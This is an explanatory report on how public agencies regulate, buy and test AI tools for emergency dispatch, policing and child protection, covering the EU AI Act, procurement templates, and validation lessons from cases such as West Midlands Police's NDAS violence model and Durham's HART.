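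After launch, the service must monitor the model and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the model no longer complies, it must immediately correct, disable or withdraw it. As a deployer, it must also suspend use if it has reason to think the model presents a risk to health, safety or rights. Many agencies have nobody with a duty to stop a tool, and these rules create that duty, although it may fall to the same two analysts who built the model.

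The service has further duties as a deployer. It must assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the model, inform its employees, and tell the people concerned that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The Act does not specify when the service must tell them. A call-taker is unlikely to have time to explain the model during a cardiac arrest, so a general public notice may have to be enough.

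### Self-assessment, rights assessment and registration

No outside body has to approve the ambulance model before launch. For every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including emergency dispatch and policing, the provider follows a procedure called "internal control". It checks its own quality system and documents, signs a declaration that the model complies, and adds the CE mark. Independent certifiers, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses through a later legal act.

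A national regulator may let an agency use its system temporarily before this process is finished, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health. In an urgent situation, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission and request it during or after use.

Public bodies must also complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. The ambulance service describes how and how often it will use the model, which groups the model may affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The service sends the results to the regulator. Since the 2026 amendment, it can reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment that EU privacy law already requires. The assessment requires only descriptions, so a service could complete it without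 measuring how often the model is wrong for, say, elderly callers, although the provider's test documents should contain figures for relevant groups.

The service then registers twice in an EU database, once as the provider of the system and once as a public body using it. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database. Entries for police uses in point 6 of Annex III go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. A police force's tool for scoring suspects would be listed there, but its call-ranking tool falls under point 5(d), so that entry would be public.

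National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce product rules, can order a provider to fix a non-compliant system or take it out of service. Breaches of the provider's duties carry fines of up to €15 million, but according to Osborne Clarke's text, each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. In some countries, the ambulance service might therefore be ordered to take its system out of service but not be fined.

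### Police predictions and family risk scores

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when objective facts already link that person to it.

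Other high-risk police uses in Annex III include assessing whether someone will become a victim of crime, assessing whether someone will offend if the assessment is not based on profiling alone, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation. Point 6 does not cover predictions about places. The European Commission gives the example of a system that predicts burglary risk in a neighbourhood without linking it to identifiable people.

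EU law does not bind West Midlands Police, a British force, but its models illustrate how the rules would apply. The knife crime and vehicle theft models score areas, so in the EU the force would probably have no duty to test them before use. The stalking model scores individuals whom the police already link to stalking or harassment, so it would probably be high-risk rather than illegal, though the force would have to show that its facts were strong enough. The version for victims would also be high-risk.

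There are good reasons to treat predictions about people more strictly than predictions about places, since a wrong score can keep affecting the person it describes. But a wrong score for a map square also affects its residents if police stop them more often. The distinction weakens as the areas get smaller. A score for one square kilometre describes thousands of people, whereas a score for a single address may describe one family. The exclusion applies only where the system does not profile individuals, and a score for one address could well count as profiling.

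Two of the San Diego sheriff's homemade tools would also mostly fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft does not generally consider number plate readers high-risk, because they identify vehicles. It treats transcription as separate from judging whether evidence is reliable, so it offers no protection against transcription errors that reverse a statement's meaning, such as dropping the word "not".

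Child protection is a less obvious gap, because Annex III has no entry for scoring the risk that a child will suffer abuse. The entry on potential victims covers tools used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, so it would not normally cover a tool used by a social services office. The entry on public services covers decisions about who is eligible for help. A score used to decide whether a family receives support might fit there, but a score used to decide which family an investigator visits first is harder to place. A city could therefore face stricter rules for a system that ranks ambulance calls than for one that ranks families for child protection visits.

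### Dates and small municipalities

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for all Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, an ambulance service in the EU can launch a call-ranking model without meeting any of the provider's duties described above, though data protection law and any medical device rules still apply.

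Agencies have longer to comply for systems already in use. If the service launches its model before 2 December 2027, the new duties apply from that date only if it significantly changes the design. Otherwise, the provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply, because the users are public authorities. (The European Commission's draft gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 because it predates the amendment.) A service that launches in November 2027 could have 32 months longer to comply than one that launches a month later, which gives it a reason to hurry when more testing would be useful.

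The rule could also discourage maintenance, such as the retraining that the Swedish model needed. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, a service that retrains a deteriorating model would have to meet the duties sooner than one that leaves it alone, which could wait until 2030. The European Commission points banks to an existing definition of a material change for credit scoring, but ambulance services have no such definition.

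The amendment expanded relief for smaller companies, which can use a simplified form for technical documentation and simplify parts of their quality system. This relief almost certainly does not cover small municipalities. The Act uses the EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which covers bodies that engage in economic activity and have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. Running a public emergency service is not normally an economic activity, and the definition also generally excludes companies in which public bodies control 25% or more of the capital or votes. A town of 5,000 people would therefore have to complete the full documentation for a model it built, while a vendor with 200 employees could use the simplified form. Municipalities can still scale their quality system to their size, and the Act directs member states to offer training and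 advice to local authorities where appropriate.

### When a dispatch tool is also a medical device

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation applies to software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease or predicting its course in individual patients. A tool that warns of a probable cardiac arrest probably has such a purpose, while one that orders calls by how long they have waited does not. The Swedish type of score is harder to classify because it helps allocate ambulances by predicting what will happen to each patient. The European Commission deals with this by limiting some of its examples of triage tools to those that perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis.

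Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body. Under Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation, a *health institution* may make a device for its own use without outside approval if the device meets the general safety and performance requirements. A health institution is an organisation whose main purpose is to treat patients or promote public health. The institution must also make and use the device under a suitable quality system, document it, publish a declaration about it and review experience from its use. It must justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance, and it cannot transfer the device to another legal entity.

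An ambulance service could probably qualify as a health institution, but a dispatch centre run by a police force or fire brigade might not. Neighbouring services with few cases have good reason to build a model together, as the two Swedish regions did, but the in-house rule's ban on transfers would prevent one service from handing its finished model to the other. Using the in-house rule also does not exempt a service from the AI Act. A device that needs no outside approval avoids the Act's high-risk category for products, but the European Commission notes that a tool within point 5(d) is then high-risk under Annex III.

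### Other countries

Few other jurisdictions place similar duties on a city that builds its own tool. The table covers general laws as passed and leaves out city ordinances.

| Jurisdiction | Is a local agency covered? | Is a test required before use? | Who can stop the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, as provider and deployer, for listed uses | Yes, from December 2027, but the agency assesses itself | The agency must; the national regulator can |
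| United Kingdom | Yes, under general law | No general accuracy test; privacy and clinical safety assessments in some cases | The data protection regulator or a court |
| Texas | Yes, under two 2025 laws | An assessment, for systems that control important decisions | The attorney general can act against banned uses |
| Canada, federal | No, federal departments only | Yes, for those departments | No power over city tools under the federal directive |
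| Ontario | Yes, where regulations name the body and the use | Only as far as regulations require | The province can restrict uses by regulation |
| South Korea | Unclear for a tool that an agency builds only for itself | Risk management; impact assessment is a duty of effort | The science ministry can order a firm to stop a violation |
| Japan | Only through general responsibilities | No | The AI law contains no power to ban a tool |

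The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. An agency must assess the effect on privacy before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk. Health bodies in England must also follow clinical safety standards for their software, which require them to record hazards and show why the risks are acceptable. An ambulance trust therefore starts with more demanding requirements than a police force.

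In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had bought the software from a vendor that kept the training data secret. A force that builds its own model could hardly offer the same excuse. However, courts normally intervene only after someone has discovered the tool and sued.

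Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans certain uses, such as social scoring by government, and requires public agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. It does not require an accuracy test. Senate Bill 1964 directs the state's technology department to set standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems in state and local government, including an assessment before deployment. This category covers only systems that make an important decision or are a controlling factor in one. A Texas city could argue that its system falls outside the category because a dispatcher always makes the decision, an argument that would fail under the EU Act. Other states regulate particular technologies. Washington, for example, requires state and local agencies to test facial recognition in operational conditions before using it for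 decisions with legal effects.

The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on government AI requires testing and an impact assessment before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, but it binds only federal agencies. A city fire department could adopt the same steps voluntarily, but nobody could enforce the memorandum against it.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an impact assessment and test for unintended biases before launch, but it does not cover municipal ambulance or police services. Ontario's 2024 Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act can apply to municipalities and children's aid societies, and is unusual in covering child protection. Its AI duties depend on regulations that specify who must do what, so the Act alone does not establish whether anyone must test a family risk score.

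South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to manage risks, ensure human oversight and keep documentation. High-impact AI includes AI used in healthcare and in some decisions by public bodies. The Act can treat public bodies as businesses if they develop or supply AI, but it is less clear than EU law, which uses the phrase "for own use", on whether this covers a fire service using its own model. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes AI research and use. It gives local governments general responsibilities and allows the national government to investigate and advise, but it sets no penalties.

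In most of these places, a city can at least demand a test in its contract with the vendor when it buys a tool, but it has no such contract when it builds its own.

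## Procurement rules and what they miss

Many governments check AI when they buy it, because a vendor has more reason to answer an agency's questions before the contract is signed than after. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls procurement the "first line of defense for responsible AI" and argues that contract terms can protect the public without new AI legislation. Most American cities buy their AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves.

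### What a contract can demand

The most detailed template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which a public buyer attaches to its main contract. For example, an ambulance service could use the clauses when buying a tool that ranks emergency calls.

Under the European clauses, the supplier must test the tool before delivery, and must do so in the service's own environment if the service asks. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign contracts before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and that some employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. A service using the clauses can sign first and still see the tool tested on its own systems before the supplier declares it ready.

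The required accuracy goes in an annex, which the template leaves blank apart from the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." If the service writes nothing specific, the supplier has to provide only an "appropriate" level. Many buyers don't know enough to choose a number. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her city asked vendors for performance figures but did not know which figures were good enough.

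The supplier delivers the tool with signed and dated test reports, a description of the training data, and accuracy figures for particular groups of people. The tool must record events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs it controls and delivers them when the contract ends. Real-time access to the logs is an optional clause. A dispatch centre should probably include it, because the centre needs to compare the tool's past scores with what happened to patients.

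The service may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. It can hire an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff and publish the conclusions. The service pays for the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. A supplier that misses the deadline for fixing a defect is in default, but the template does not explicitly let the service end the contract when this happens. A service that wants that right should write it into the main agreement. The service can demand its data back in a common file format, which makes it easier to switch suppliers.

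A buyer may also apply the clauses to an algorithmic system that falls outside the AI Act because it does not legally count as AI. An emergency service could therefore demand the same tests for a dispatch protocol with fixed rules.

The EU's model clauses for AI procurement are only a template. The European Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position. It also offers a light version for AI that is not high-risk. Before the EU had settled the AI Act's final text, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells predicted that most purchases would fall under the light version (*No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*). In emergency services, tools that rank calls belong under the full version, while transcription tools would normally fall under the light one.

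### American templates and the evidence on them

San José began organising other agencies after vendors hesitated to give it information about privacy and data use, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies joined the first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its two main purchasing templates are a questionnaire and a contract addendum.

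The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a questionnaire with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about what their system does, how they trained it and how well it performs. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed sheets. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale, where the lowest score meant little or no relevant information.

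Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named or alluded to a measure without giving a number. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn little from that figure without a description of the test. Another answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time, which doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

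The study covers local government AI in general, so the figures for emergency products alone could differ. The reasons vendors gave would also apply to those products. Vendors expected competitors to obtain anything they wrote through public records requests, and many had built on another company's model and did not know what it was trained on. Some treated the sheet as advertising. The coalition mainly checks that sheets are complete. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract, but a mandatory sheet could contain just as little unless somebody has the power to reject it for lacking results.

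The coalition's vendor agreement is stronger because it becomes part of the contract. It requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, to remedy them, and to give the agency a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. Vendors also resisted such requests. One told a city that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That city required an AI review before purchase, and the official in charge refused to buy. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, and purchases went ahead after vendors failed to meet the city's standards.

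### Standards and national guidance

The international engineering association IEEE (2025) published IEEE 3119, a 177-page standard for buying AI. It covers six stages: defining the problem, preparing the call for bids, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. One reseller charges about €167 for a digital copy, which even a small agency could afford.

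The standard's scope is a bigger limitation. The project description that the IEEE Standards Association approved in 2021 included systems that governments develop in-house or jointly with private firms, but the published standard covers only commercial products and gives no specific guidance on in-house or joint projects. A city that builds its own call-ranking tool can use the six stages, but it has to work out for itself what "vendor evaluation" means when the developers are its own employees.

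In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) has rules on buying AI as well as using it. Its memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to seek, where practicable, demonstrations and tests in conditions close to those in which they will use the product. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. A specialised dispatch product would not be exempt.

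The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency for the federal government, has since written AI contract language that took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Neither document binds a county 911 centre.

The United Kingdom's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which the government's Office for AI issued in 2020, are shorter and more general. They advise buyers to assess their data before inviting bids, consider the AI's limitations when comparing bids, and avoid opaque algorithms and dependence on one vendor. The Office wrote them mainly for central government. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed the guidance available to local councils and concluded that it gave no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest.

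| Instrument | Issued by | Does it bind a local agency? | Evidence from the seller | Research on its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | European Commission, for a network of public buyers | Only if the agency puts them in a contract | Test reports, accuracy by group, logs, access for auditors | Legal commentary; apparently no study of results |
| GovAI FactSheet | Coalition of US state and local agencies | Only if the agency adopts it | Answers to 23 questions, with no minimum standard | Kuehnert and colleagues |
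| GovAI vendor agreement | The same coalition | Only if the agency puts it in a contract | Incident plan and a means of monitoring and audit | Interviews by Johnson and colleagues |
| IEEE 3119 | IEEE | No | Whatever the buyer requests at each stage | Apparently none |
| US purchasing memorandum | OMB | No, federal agencies only | Demonstrations and tests where practicable | Apparently none |
| UK guidelines | Office for AI | No | Whatever the buyer requests | Ada Lovelace Institute's review of guidance |

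The FactSheet is the only instrument here with a systematic study of what vendors supplied, and the results were poor. That gives little reason to assume the others work better.

### How tools get past the checks

All these instruments work best when an agency invites bids, compares them and negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI in other ways. They relied on interviews rather than a count of purchases, but employees in several cities described the same routes.

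Staff can buy a low-priced AI system without a tender, because cities let them use a purchasing card for inexpensive items. A procurement director explained that the thresholds use cost to measure risk. That may work for office furniture, but a general-purpose chatbot can cost almost nothing and still garble a patient's symptoms in a call summary. An IT leader in another city knew little about what departments bought below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars. Staff who buy this way usually accept the vendor's standard terms, so the agency gets no right to audit the system and no accuracy requirement.

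Free tools can avoid procurement altogether. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software, fitted to local data, as a "philanthropic gift". In 2018 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that the arrangement had begun in 2012 and had never gone through public procurement. The software informed some of the most sensitive judgements the police make by helping to identify people likely to commit violence or become victims of it.

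A free trial can still be a proper test. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) reports that San Antonio ran nearly 30 time-limited pilots with vendors, including tests of AI cameras and chatbots for residents, and used the results to advise city leaders. A research project may even bring more scrutiny than a tender, as it did for the Swedish ambulance tool, which had a trial and a monitoring committee. But a pilot with no end date and no agreed measure of success can become part of normal operations without anyone deciding to keep it.

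Agencies can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, a practice known as "piggybacking". This saves a small agency months of work. But the agency often accepts the original terms unchanged, and a test that satisfied the first buyer may not apply to the new agency's callers.

Other tools arrive through software the agency already has. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had added AI features under existing contracts, and that some refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but a 911 centre could not drop its dispatch software so easily. The Washington, DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* has a section on changes to AI after a contract is awarded, and the EU clauses allow an extra audit after a "substantial modification". However, as under the AI Act, that term excludes updates the supplier planned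 for. A buyer could close that gap by requiring new AI features to arrive switched off and stay off until the agency has tested them.

Tools that an agency's own staff build avoid procurement most completely, since there is no seller to question.

### An add-on in Chula Vista

In March 2026 the city council of Chula Vista, near San Diego, voted unanimously to expand its contract with Axon, a police technology company. The expansion added Prepared, a commercial product for the city's 911 centre. Local news outlet inewsource reported that Prepared transcribes calls live, drafts summaries, translates for callers who do not speak English and alerts dispatchers to keywords. Human dispatchers still answer the calls. Kim Howard, the police department's communications systems manager, told the council that the centre was short-staffed and that the product would reduce the mental load on dispatchers.

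The city already had a four-year contract with Axon worth nearly $1 million. Prepared was included in that price, so the council had no new spending to weigh and no competing bids to compare. Howard addressed two standard questions for any software purchase, saying that the city would own the data and that Axon had reported no known data breaches. But inewsource's account of the meeting includes no figures on how accurately the keyword alerts catch the calls they should. No council members or members of the public commented on the product.

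Rerouting non-emergency calls was the least settled part of the package. After the vote, a police spokesperson told inewsource that the department did not yet have details of how AI would do this and would evaluate the platform during the rollout. It is reasonable to learn how a product behaves before deciding how to use it, but the council approved the riskiest part of the package before anyone had settled how it would work.

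Chula Vista could have approved transcription and translation immediately and made rerouting conditional on results from a trial period, with a limit on how many urgent calls the software could misroute. Axon said that more than 1,000 agencies use Prepared, so the city could have asked other centres for their error rates before setting the limit.

Chula Vista is a fairly mild example of this route, because the council held a public vote and a reporter asked questions afterwards. Another centre could get the same product as a free update without a vote or any questions from the press.

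### Holding an agency's own tool to the same standard

If a ranking tool wrongly places a patient second, the patient waits just as long whether a vendor or the service's own analysts wrote the code. A service that would refuse to buy such a tool without a test report has little reason to use a homemade one that lacks a report.

In-house analysts may deserve more trust than a sales team because they have nothing to sell, know the records, and can correct a fault the same day. These advantages justify dropping some of the questions a buyer would ask. But analysts who have spent a year on a model also want it to succeed, and so does a chief who has announced it. A purchase involves two parties with different interests. When an agency builds its own tool, it has to create the second party by giving someone outside the project the buyer's role.

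Requiring evidence for bought tools but not for homemade ones would also give a department in a hurry a reason to build its own. With AI to write the code, doing so is no longer a large project, as the San Diego deputy's transcription program showed.

Much of a contract can be left out, because it only settles matters between two organisations. The rest translates fairly directly:

| What a buyer would put in the contract | Equivalent for a tool built in-house |
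|---|---|
| Required accuracy | The head of dispatch sets it before the analysts run the test |
| Test report | The analysts sign it and give it to the head of dispatch |
| Access to logs | The service stores each score with the time and the version of the model |
| Notice of changes | The analysts repeat the test before they release a new version |
| Right to audit | Someone outside the team can rerun the test |
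| Way out | A named manager can switch the tool off, and staff can work without it |
| Indemnity, licences, ownership of data | Usually unnecessary |

The obvious objection is that this puts contract paperwork on a team of two analysts who may also produce the service's monthly statistics. The full EU template, with its eight annexes, would certainly be too much. The items in the table should need only a few pages, most of which the analysts could write from notes they already have. The test takes much longer, particularly at a service with few serious cases, but that work comes from needing to know whether the tool is accurate. Removing the forms would not remove it. (An agency in the EU will owe more documentation than this for a high-risk tool in any case.)

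Independent review is harder for a small team to provide. In a team of two analysts, both have a stake in a model that one builds and the other checks. Two neighbouring services could review each other's tools instead, where privacy rules allow. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that GovAI members share their experiences of products they bought, and members could use the same network to circulate test reports for tools they built.

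On the FactSheet evidence, vendors often fail this standard too, so an agency that applied it to its own analysts would be asking more of them than it gets from companies. That is a reason to press vendors harder, and sometimes to run the test without them. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study had bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to do them. City staff devised their own measures and monitored the system.

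The paperwork objection is strongest for tools that can do little harm, such as an assistant that sorts complaints about rubbish collection. Agencies should therefore base the amount of checking on the harm a tool's errors could cause, since its price and origin are poor guides to that. If two analysts cannot find time to test a tool that ranks patients, they will probably not find time to maintain it either, and their service may be better off without it.

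## Tests on past records

Two analysts who build a tool for their own ambulance service can start with retrospective validation, a test on past calls with known outcomes. The Swedish ranking model went through such a test before its trial. But small mistakes in setting up the test can make a useless model look excellent.

### Running the test

Suppose the service has call records from 2021 to 2025 and wants to predict which patients will be admitted to a hospital ward or die within 30 days.

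1. The analysts write down who gets a prediction, at what moment in the call, of which event, and over what period.
2. They rebuild each record as it stood at that moment, and remove everything staff added later.
3. They split the calls by date. The model learns from 2021 to 2024, and the analysts lock the 2025 calls away.
4. Using only the earlier calls, they choose the variables, the type of model and the cut-off.
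5. They run the finished model once on the 2025 calls and count its hits, misses and false alarms, overall and for groups such as elderly patients.
6. They score the dispatchers' own priorities, or a simple rule, on the same calls.

Splitting the calls by date is closer to real use, where a model trained on past calls is applied to new callers and new habits of note-taking. A random split is easier but usually overstates the model's performance. Calls from the same week, nurse or frequent caller end up in both the training and test sets, so many test cases resemble those the model has already seen.

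The analysts should run the final test only once. If they test 20 versions on the 2025 calls and keep the best, the test has become part of training, and some of that version's advantage will be luck. The training and test data also need a gap between them as long as the prediction period. On 1 January 2025, nobody could have known the 30-day outcome of a call from late December, so that call should not be in the training data.

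*Leakage* occurs when a model learns from information that would not have existed at the moment of prediction. A nurse might correct her notes after the ambulance crew radios back. The stored record shows the corrected note as part of the call, so a model trained on it will appear to predict what the crew found. On a live call the correction isn't there yet, and the model's accuracy drops. Analysts can also cause leakage when they prepare the data, for instance by filling gaps in the training calls with an average calculated from the test calls.

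### The Most Serious Violence model

In Britain, a coding error survived a test on past records, an internal review and several months of presentations. The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) was a police AI project that the Home Office funded and West Midlands Police led on behalf of other forces. Staff from the consultancy Accenture worked on it, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Minutes and Advice* (2019). Its models were therefore built with a partner. (The Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, publishes the papers of the ethics committee that advises on such projects.)

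The project's Most Serious Violence (MSV) model estimated how likely people already in police records were to commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within 24 months. It used crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and data on organised crime groups. The strongest predictors included age, the number of recent arrests, links to other people in the records, and how often the word "knife" appeared in intelligence about the person.

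As the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) sets out, a person counted as an offender only if police had *charged* them. A charge depends on someone reporting the crime, officers identifying a suspect and prosecutors finding enough evidence, so the test measured how well the model predicted charges. Arrests and intelligence reports, which the model used as predictors, also depend on where officers look. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have more predictors on file and more charges, and the model can score well partly by predicting police attention. Holding records back does not help, because the held-back records have the same slant. (Police records can also feed back into later predictions.)

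The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *NDAS An overview* (2019) describes the test, which used West Midlands data on 2,427,693 people. Of these, 1,317 went on to commit the offence, or about one in 1,800. To save computing time, the team dropped people with only minor offences on record, which halved the population and lost 140 of the offenders. It trained the model on 70% of the people with a crime recorded before 2014 and tested it on the other 30%. It then ran an "out-of-time" test on people with a crime recorded in 2014 or 2015. The slides do not mention a two-year gap between the training and test periods.

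The table shows some of the results that the team presented in November 2019 and later withdrew.

| Force and cut-off score | People flagged | Later charged | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, 60% | 2,016 | 371 | 18.4% | 30.8% |
| West Midlands, 70% | 705 | 240 | 34.0% | 19.9% |
| West Midlands, 82% | 136 | 74 | 54.4% | 6.1% |
| West Yorkshire, 50% | 1,187 | 183 | 15.4% | 26.6% |
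| West Yorkshire, 70% | 134 | 99 | 73.9% | 14.4% |

The only result on the team's summary slide was a "73% precision rate", which came from the force where the model did better, at its strictest cut-off. At that setting the model missed about six in seven offenders, and the West Midlands version missed 94%. Among the 136 people flagged in the West Midlands were another eight whom police had suspected of serious violence but not charged. The test counted all eight as false alarms, and nobody can tell from the records how many really were false alarms.

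The results were suspiciously good before anyone found the error. A flagged person was about 1,000 times as likely to face a charge as the average person in the West Midlands database. The gap is smaller in a fair comparison, because everyone in the out-of-time test had a recent crime on record. Still, when a model appears to predict a very rare event this well, its builders should check for leakage first.

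The project's "delivery partner" assigned a reviewer from outside the project, who suggested a more balanced training set, other types of model and a different selection of variables. None of the suggestions listed in the briefing note concerned how the team had defined the training data, which is where the error was. A reviewer can easily miss a fault in the code by reading only the method and the results, and has a better chance of finding it by rebuilding the dataset from the raw records.

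The team itself found the error while preparing the model for use. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020) describes it as a coding error "in the definition of the training dataset" but gives no further detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a form of leakage. After correcting it, the team could not predict a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision" from the available data.

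One member of the ethics committee called this a "stark reminder" of the risks, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020). Inaccurate predictions could have led to sanctions against people nobody had reason to suspect. The team replied that it would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based on the model alone. The committee asked the team to consider whether police data could support predictions of violence at all. By then the team had begun trying other versions of the question.

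### A new question and a small comparison

The team had believed that 54 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire, would commit a first gun or knife offence. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020), the main account of what followed, the team told the committee that the true precision was "significantly lower" and that it had fixed the flaw.

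The team then compared five versions of the question. The version with the highest precision covered any serious violence, rather than only first offences with a gun or knife. Of roughly 400,000 people, 1.9% would commit such violence, about 35 times the original base rate. A higher base rate raises precision by itself, so the improvement is little evidence that the model was better. The team recognised that the new question was also less useful, because many of the people at highest risk were already well known to police, who had often tried to intervene.

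The team therefore proposed using the model to narrow lists that police forces already made. On one snapshot of past data, the team reproduced West Midlands Police's method for choosing people for Project Guardian, the force's programme against youth knife crime.

| Group | People | Committed serious violence within two years | Did so with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| The force's own list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
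| Those on the list whom the model also flagged | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Those on the list whom the model did not flag | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

The last row is calculated from the other two. This test was better than the original one because it examined what the model added to existing practice, but the numbers are too small to show whether it added anything. If the model's flags were unrelated to violence, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 13 of 29 and 11 of 36 about three times in ten. A force that concentrated on the 29 would also have passed over 11 of the 24 people who went on to be violent. The team called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready for use.

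On 1 July 2020 the ethics committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020), members had too little information on how the model improved on current decisions and why its accuracy was sufficient. They also wanted detailed safeguards against unfair or coercive treatment of young people, and said they had raised these concerns more than once.

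The project paused the model because it used predictive analytics, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021). The team moved on to a separate dashboard on violent crime with no predictive modelling, so there are no predictions to compare with later events. The dashboard still places the top 10% of people by recent recorded harm in a "High Harm" group, and officers could treat that label much as they would a high risk score.

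### Durham's custody model

Durham Constabulary in north-east England had been using a different model of this type, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), for several years. It had built HART with the University of Cambridge. The tool predicted whether people in custody would commit a serious offence (high risk), a lesser offence (moderate risk) or no offence (low risk) over the next two years. Officers used the forecast to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered people at moderate risk an alternative to prosecution.

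HART was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It had 509 trees and used 34 variables, mostly about past offending, along with age, sex and postcode. The developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. It put about 69% of cases in the right group on records from that period, but only about 63% on custody events from 2013. Holding back a later year of records for testing makes it possible to detect this kind of drop.

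The developers distinguished two kinds of error. In a *dangerous* error, the model underestimated the risk and the person went on to commit a serious offence. In a *cautious* error, it overestimated the risk. They deliberately weighted the model towards cautious errors, which is reasonable if the main concern is future victims. But a person HART wrongly rated high risk could lose the chance to avoid prosecution. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so a police force choosing a model needs to know the rate of each.

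Critics objected to HART's use of postcodes and other social data, which can stand in for poverty. Durham had stopped using HART by 2021, citing the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements. Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace, who assessed MSV as chair and vice-chair of the West Midlands committee, had co-written a 2018 journal article about the lessons from HART.

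### Tests that stop a project, and tests that nobody reads

A test on past records can keep an agency from building a bad tool. At the July 2020 meeting, the West Midlands force's in-house Data Analytics Lab reported on a plan to predict violence from officers' reports of community tension. Reports of tension had stayed fairly stable while violence rose, and the lab could not link the two with meaningful accuracy. It dropped the model, and the committee commended the analysts.

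The committee also discussed the lab's proposal for a knife crime model at the same meeting. A member asked whether the force could already see which areas were at higher risk. The analyst replied that the main hotspots had been in and around the city centres for about 20 years, and that the model's real value would be in finding unusual locations. If so, the lab should not report overall accuracy, because a model could score well by naming the city centres every month. It would need to measure how often the model correctly warned of an injury somewhere else.

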